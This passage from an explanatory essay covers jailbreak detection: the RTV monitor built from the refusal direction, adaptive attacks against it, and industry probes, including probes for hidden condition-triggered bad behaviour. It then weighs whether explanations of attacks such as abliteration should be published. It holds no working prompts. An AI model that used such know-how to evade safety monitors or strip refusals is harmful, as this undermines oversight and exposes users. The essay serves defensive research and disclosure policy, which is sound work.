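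In the same study, the researchers then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), from the refusal direction. RTV measures the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens of the prompt. This gives 15 numbers, which the researchers call a fingerprint. The fingerprints of plain harmful and plain harmless prompts formed two groups. The fingerprints of prompts that had evaded JBShield fell between them, with values near zero.

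For each group, RTV calculates the Mahalanobis distance

*d* = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*))

where *f* is the new prompt's fingerprint, *μ* is the group's average, and Σ records how much the 15 numbers vary and how they vary together. It flags the prompt if it is far from both groups.

Suppose a fingerprint had two unrelated numbers, each with a typical spread of 0.1. Harmless prompts average (−0.2, −0.2) and harmful ones (0.4, 0.4). A prompt at (0.1, 0.1) is three spreads from each average on both numbers, so its distance from either group is √(9 + 9) = 4.2. With a threshold of 3, RTV would flag it. A plain harmful request at (0.4, 0.5) has a distance of 1 from the harmful group and would pass. RTV flags only prompts that resemble neither group and leaves plain harmful requests to the model's refusal training. It therefore needs no examples of jailbreaks, while JBShield needs 30 of each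 type and assumes that the defender knows which type is coming.

RTV flagged all 164 prompts designed to beat JBShield. On nine standard types of jailbreak, it caught every example of five types, but only 72% of one other type, compared with JBShield's 97%, and 58% of PAIR's rewritten requests, compared with JBShield's 77%. The researchers set RTV to flag about 5% of ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. That is a hundred times the refusal rate of Anthropic's system, and far too high for a public chat service unless something else checks the flagged prompts. With false alarms held to 1%, RTV caught 81% of the 164 prompts.

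The researchers also attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps as the one against JBShield. They argue that the attacker's two aims conflict, because lowering the refusal signal moves a prompt away from the harmless pattern. Their own measurements suggest the reverse, since the prompts that lowered the signal had moved from the harmful group towards the harmless one. The attack formula, as printed, has two terms that work against each other, so the low success rate may partly reflect a badly designed attack. The tests also covered only one model, Llama 3 8B. RTV is promising, but other researchers still need to test it with their own attacks.

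### Where the monitors came from

Nobody could have designed RTV without knowing about the refusal direction, and its design follows quite closely from the finding that adversarial suffixes weaken the signal along that direction. RTV draws more directly on an explanation of attacks than any other monitor here does, but there is no sign that any company uses it.

The probes that companies do use have a different origin. Kramár and colleagues trace them to 2016, when researchers began training small classifiers on neural networks to find out what information each layer contained. The direct forerunner of Anthropic's system, described by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, was designed to save money. It detected jailbreaks by reusing computation that the monitored model had already done, instead of running a second model.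 Earlier probes at Anthropic targeted hidden bad behaviour that appears only in certain conditions. The researchers built a detector from the difference between a "yes" and a "no" answer to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", and it distinguished almost perfectly between conditions that triggered the behaviour and conditions that did not.

Explanations of jailbreaks may have encouraged this work. For example, evidence that harmful and harmless requests form separate clusters gives developers a reason to expect a probe to succeed. But they can also find out whether a probe works by training one. Google's team improved its probes by understanding how averages behave on long prompts, and by letting an AI system generate and test about 2,500 designs. The system found on its own that taking the highest score works well.

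Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the two approaches more directly. They built detectors for harmful text without training on labelled examples, choosing individual neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. These detectors generally beat searches for keywords or similar text, but usually did less well than trained classifiers. Understanding what a part of the model does can therefore replace some labelled data, which is useful when a new kind of misuse has few examples. A large company with plenty of examples needs this less. Anthropic's probe, for example, reads activations from every layer at every token, and training determines which of them matter.

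## When should an explanation of an attack be published?

Attackers can read the same papers as defenders, so anyone who works out why an attack succeeds has to decide how much to publish. Arditi and colleagues published the refusal direction after judging that doing so would barely change the risk from open-weight models. AI researchers argued about a similar decision in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news. Critics answered with arguments from software security, saying that malicious people would build their own version anyway, that defenders need to know about an attack to prepare for it, and that secrecy doesn't work.

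In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether those arguments hold for AI. They asked only whether publication increases or reduces misuse, and set aside the wider benefits of open science.

### What each side gains

Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the argument, which researchers sometimes make, that another team would soon have published the same result. They suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. By that standard, Arditi and colleagues could not justify publishing their edit by arguing that another team would probably have published it within months.

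Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money or further expertise. Publication therefore most helps people who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Releasing code or ready-made tools widens this range to include people who could do nothing with the idea alone. The automated tool for abliteration, for example, brought in people who could not have used the 2024 paper on its own.

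How much an explanation helps defenders also depends on whether they already knew it, whether they can use it, how many people will work on a solution, whether one exists, and how easily it can spread. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Burglars could use the discovery immediately, but the only complete remedy was to replace each building's whole lock system, which was expensive.

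### Why software is a special case

Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Flaws are also common and fairly easy to find, so attackers may discover one even if nobody publishes it. These are good reasons for publishing software flaws once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that much AI research meets the same conditions. AI can imitate people, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. They described criminals who used an artificial voice to pose as a company's chief executive by phone. That fraud exploits people's trust in a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it widely would mean monitoring people's calls. The defenders are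 also often large technology companies, which are the most likely to make the same discovery on their own. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this would happen more often than it does with computer security research.

Only part of this applies to jailbreaks. The weakness is in a program that the developer can change, but a complete patch is much harder to produce, as Google DeepMind found with Gemini 2.5. The point about large companies applies strongly, because only the operator of a closed model can study its activations.

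### The debate about interpretability research

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) discussed research into how a network's components produce its behaviour. They worried less about jailbreaks than about the possibility that understanding a model better could help someone build a more powerful one before anyone learns to make such models safe. Two papers on improving models had already cited Anthropic's work on induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern, as a main motivation. In a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, one of the two authors recalled that public concern about a new model design called H3 had prompted the discussion, but did not think H3 should change anyone's view much.

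Hobbhahn and Chan saw strong reasons to publish. Newcomers can build on published work, other researchers can find its mistakes, and the field gains academic standing. But nobody can take back a publication, and a few findings probably account for most of the benefit and most of the harm, so a run of harmless papers is weak evidence that the next will be harmless. They recommended showing the riskiest work to a few trusted people first and publishing low-risk work widely.

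They also invited other researchers to respond. Stephen Casper thought that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. Neel Nanda said much the same, and warned that worrying about indirect effects could paralyse the field. Nate Soares wanted a large community that shared its findings freely among its members but not with outsiders.

Two commenters on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* disagree about how much harm secrecy would do. One argues that safety and capability belong to "one tech tree", so researchers can rarely tell in advance which one an insight will help more. The other quotes a writer who compares interpretability to cars and software libraries, which became good because thousands of people used them and made small improvements. If interpretability progresses the same way, secrecy would slow it far more than if progress depended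 on a single big insight.

The concern about capability has gained some support since then. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits long study of attention mechanisms with many fundamental improvements to models, though much of that study was informal.

The refusal direction would probably have met Hobbhahn and Chan's 2023 criteria for publication, yet people have used it to make thousands of models that rarely refuse. Hobbhahn and Chan considered methods for detecting what a model represents, such as probes, to be fairly low-risk because they rarely have major implications. The refusal direction is closely related to a probe, and it did little to make models more capable. Researchers who explain an attack need to consider how the explanation could be misused, as well as whether it makes models more capable.

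### False confidence

Nasr and colleagues admit that people could misuse the automated attack they used against twelve defences. They decided that not publishing would be more dangerous, because developers would keep deploying defences that only appear to work. They also report that defences with near-perfect scores on public benchmarks are often the easiest to break with new attacks, so anyone relying on those scores needed someone to publish a stronger test. Their attack also adapted existing ideas, so attackers probably learned less from the paper than defenders did.

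Openness about defences helps in the same way. For example, Muhamed and colleagues could check the results reported for ReFAT because someone had released a model trained with it.

This is a strong argument for publishing the fact that a defence fails and the method that revealed it, but a weaker one for publishing every working prompt, since most readers can learn that a defence is unreliable without seeing the prompts. Once defenders know that static tests are misleading, they learn less from another broken defence of the same type, while each new working attack may still help an attacker.

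### Telling the developer first

Software researchers normally report a flaw privately and publish later. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) call for the same practice in AI. They write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know about the existing channels. Some jailbreaks work on many companies' models, but companies don't normally share reports, so the person who finds such a jailbreak may have to fill in a different form for each developer. Many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. Longpre and colleagues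 built a tool that can send a single report to several developers and databases.

Delaying publication protects people only if the developer uses the time to fix the flaw. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from December, relays a researcher's complaint that a jailbreak of Anthropic's chatbots still works and that nobody at the company answers emails about it. This is one person's account.

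The evaluation organisation Transluce decides case by case when to publish. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it gives developers advance notice of a flaw if nearly everyone would agree that the flaw is undesirable, malicious people could soon use it to do real harm, and a specific fix is feasible. These criteria cover the most serious safeguard failures, such as jailbreaks that work on almost any request. The policy puts most other problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. Making notice depend on a feasible fix is consistent with Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis, because delaying publication is hard to justify if nobody can use the time to fix the flaw.

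### Publishing the finding without the recipe

Researchers can also publish only part of their work. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards weaken over a conversation, describes the successful strategies in general terms and withholds the exact prompts. Its author did not notify the developers, because the strategies were already well known. For *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), the researchers contacted the affected companies, published cleaned-up prompts, and shared full transcripts only with those companies and peer reviewers.

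The most detailed publication policy comes from the industry consortium MLCommons. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with known types of jailbreak and found that the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. Their October report sorts its evidence by who may see it.

| Material | Public | Authorised reviewers only |
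|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Broad categories, based on how they work | Identity of each attack, prompts and code |
| Results | Overall score for each model; scores by type of harm or attack, averaged over all models | Each model's scores by type of harm or attack |
| Grading | Rules and measured error rates | Grading models, their prompts and thresholds |

Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm, not the typical one. For weapons of mass destruction, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than an average over all models. They had similar concerns about child sexual exploitation, but child-safety experts told them that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to such abuse. They plan to publish those results once they can attach margins of error. They also withheld the other detailed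 results for individual models because the automated grader still makes too many mistakes.

Keeping the prompts secret protects the benchmark as well as the public. A developer who had them could train a model to refuse those exact prompts and get a better score without making the model any safer. Protecting the benchmark may be the larger benefit here, because the attacks came from published papers and other people's reports, where a determined attacker could find them. But secrecy also means that outsiders have to trust the reviewers. By October, one member organisation had reviewed the attack code.

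MLCommons can explain how each category of attack works without giving anyone a working prompt. Explaining the refusal direction, however, gives away most of the attack. Anyone who has a model's weights and knows how to compute the direction can do the rest with modest programming skill. Arditi and colleagues could have slowed some people down by withholding their code, but publishing their main finding meant revealing the attack.

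### Does a published fix tell attackers where to look?

A fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had AI agents attack and defend five pieces of software whose flaws had no public write-up. A defending agent tried to repair the program, and an attacking agent that could read the repair then tried to break in. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender moved first and changed the code.

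We can't tell from this how much the attacker gained from reading the repair, because the study didn't compare it with attackers who couldn't read it. The attacker also won whenever the repair broke the program, and Heldt and colleagues checked only five rounds closely enough to tell what had happened. Many of the repairs may have been bad. On two of the five programs, which account for 25 of the rounds, AI systems scored zero in a separate test of their repairs. The rounds also weren't independent, since the same agents kept working on the same software.

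In one of the rounds that the team checked, the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the repair and then succeeded anyway. So a visible fix can fail this way, but the study doesn't show how often. In another part of the study, some other attack still succeeded in 92 of 524 tests after the original attack had stopped working. Some of those tests were of unfinished repairs, but fixes that stop only the known attack are evidently common.

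Against one of the twelve defences, Nasr and colleagues' jailbreak attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Publishing the defence's design would therefore help attackers, but the defence already failed most of the time without that help.

The analogy with software is also imperfect. A software patch shows which lines of code it changed, whereas further training changes many of a model's weights without showing why. Users of a closed model can't see the weights, and might notice only that a prompt has stopped working. They learn more if the company publishes a paper about the fix. Attackers who have an open-weight model can compare the old and new versions, but they have little reason to, because they can keep using the old one.

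### A flaw in a closed model

Suppose researchers find out why a family of jailbreaks works on a closed model. Attackers can probably find working prompts by trial and error, but an explanation based on activations they can't access is of little direct use to them. The operator can use both the prompts and the explanation, and can protect every user with one update.

Explaining an attack on a language model is similar enough to disclosing a software vulnerability for a similar rule to apply. Researchers should tell the operator, allow time for a fix, and then publish the explanation without the working prompts. Anthropic did something similar when it described two kinds of attack on its old filters in the same paper that described their replacement.

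Fixes will usually be partial, so researchers who waited for a complete one might never publish. Agreeing on a deadline in advance avoids this. For software flaws, researchers often wait only about a month, but retraining a model may take longer than adding a filter. Researchers usually develop their explanations on open-weight models, but if the same attack works on several closed models, they need to tell all the operators before they publish.

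### A flaw in weights that people have downloaded

Attackers who have downloaded a model's weights can directly use an explanation of how an attack works inside the model. The developer can train a safer version but can't replace the copies people already have, and someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to install the new one. This is worse than the problem with master keys, because a building's owner wants safer locks. Maple and colleagues say the danger of publishing is especially great for models that "cannot be centrally patched".

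Warning the developer privately doesn't fix the copies of a model already in circulation. It could still help with the next model, since the developer might change the training or decide not to release the weights. Neither step necessarily requires telling the public how to exploit the flaw.

Whether to publish depends mostly on what people can already do. If an existing method achieves the same result as cheaply and easily, withholding the explanation achieves little. Arditi and colleagues had a reasonable case for publishing, because fine-tuning could already remove refusal. An explanation that gave attackers an ability they couldn't get otherwise would call for much more caution, and perhaps for sharing it only with developers and trusted researchers.

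The case for withholding easy-to-use tools is stronger than the case for withholding explanations. Tools help the people least able to carry out an attack on their own, and they add little to anyone's understanding. However, Shevlane and Dafoe warn that publishing an idea without tools often leads other people to build them. This happened with abliteration. Researchers who publish an explanation should therefore assume that somebody will eventually make it easy to use.

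The danger also grows with the model's abilities. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers say open-weight models are helping China close the AI capability gap with the United States. Researchers who found a similar weakness today could not argue, as Arditi and colleagues did in 2024, that little was at stake.
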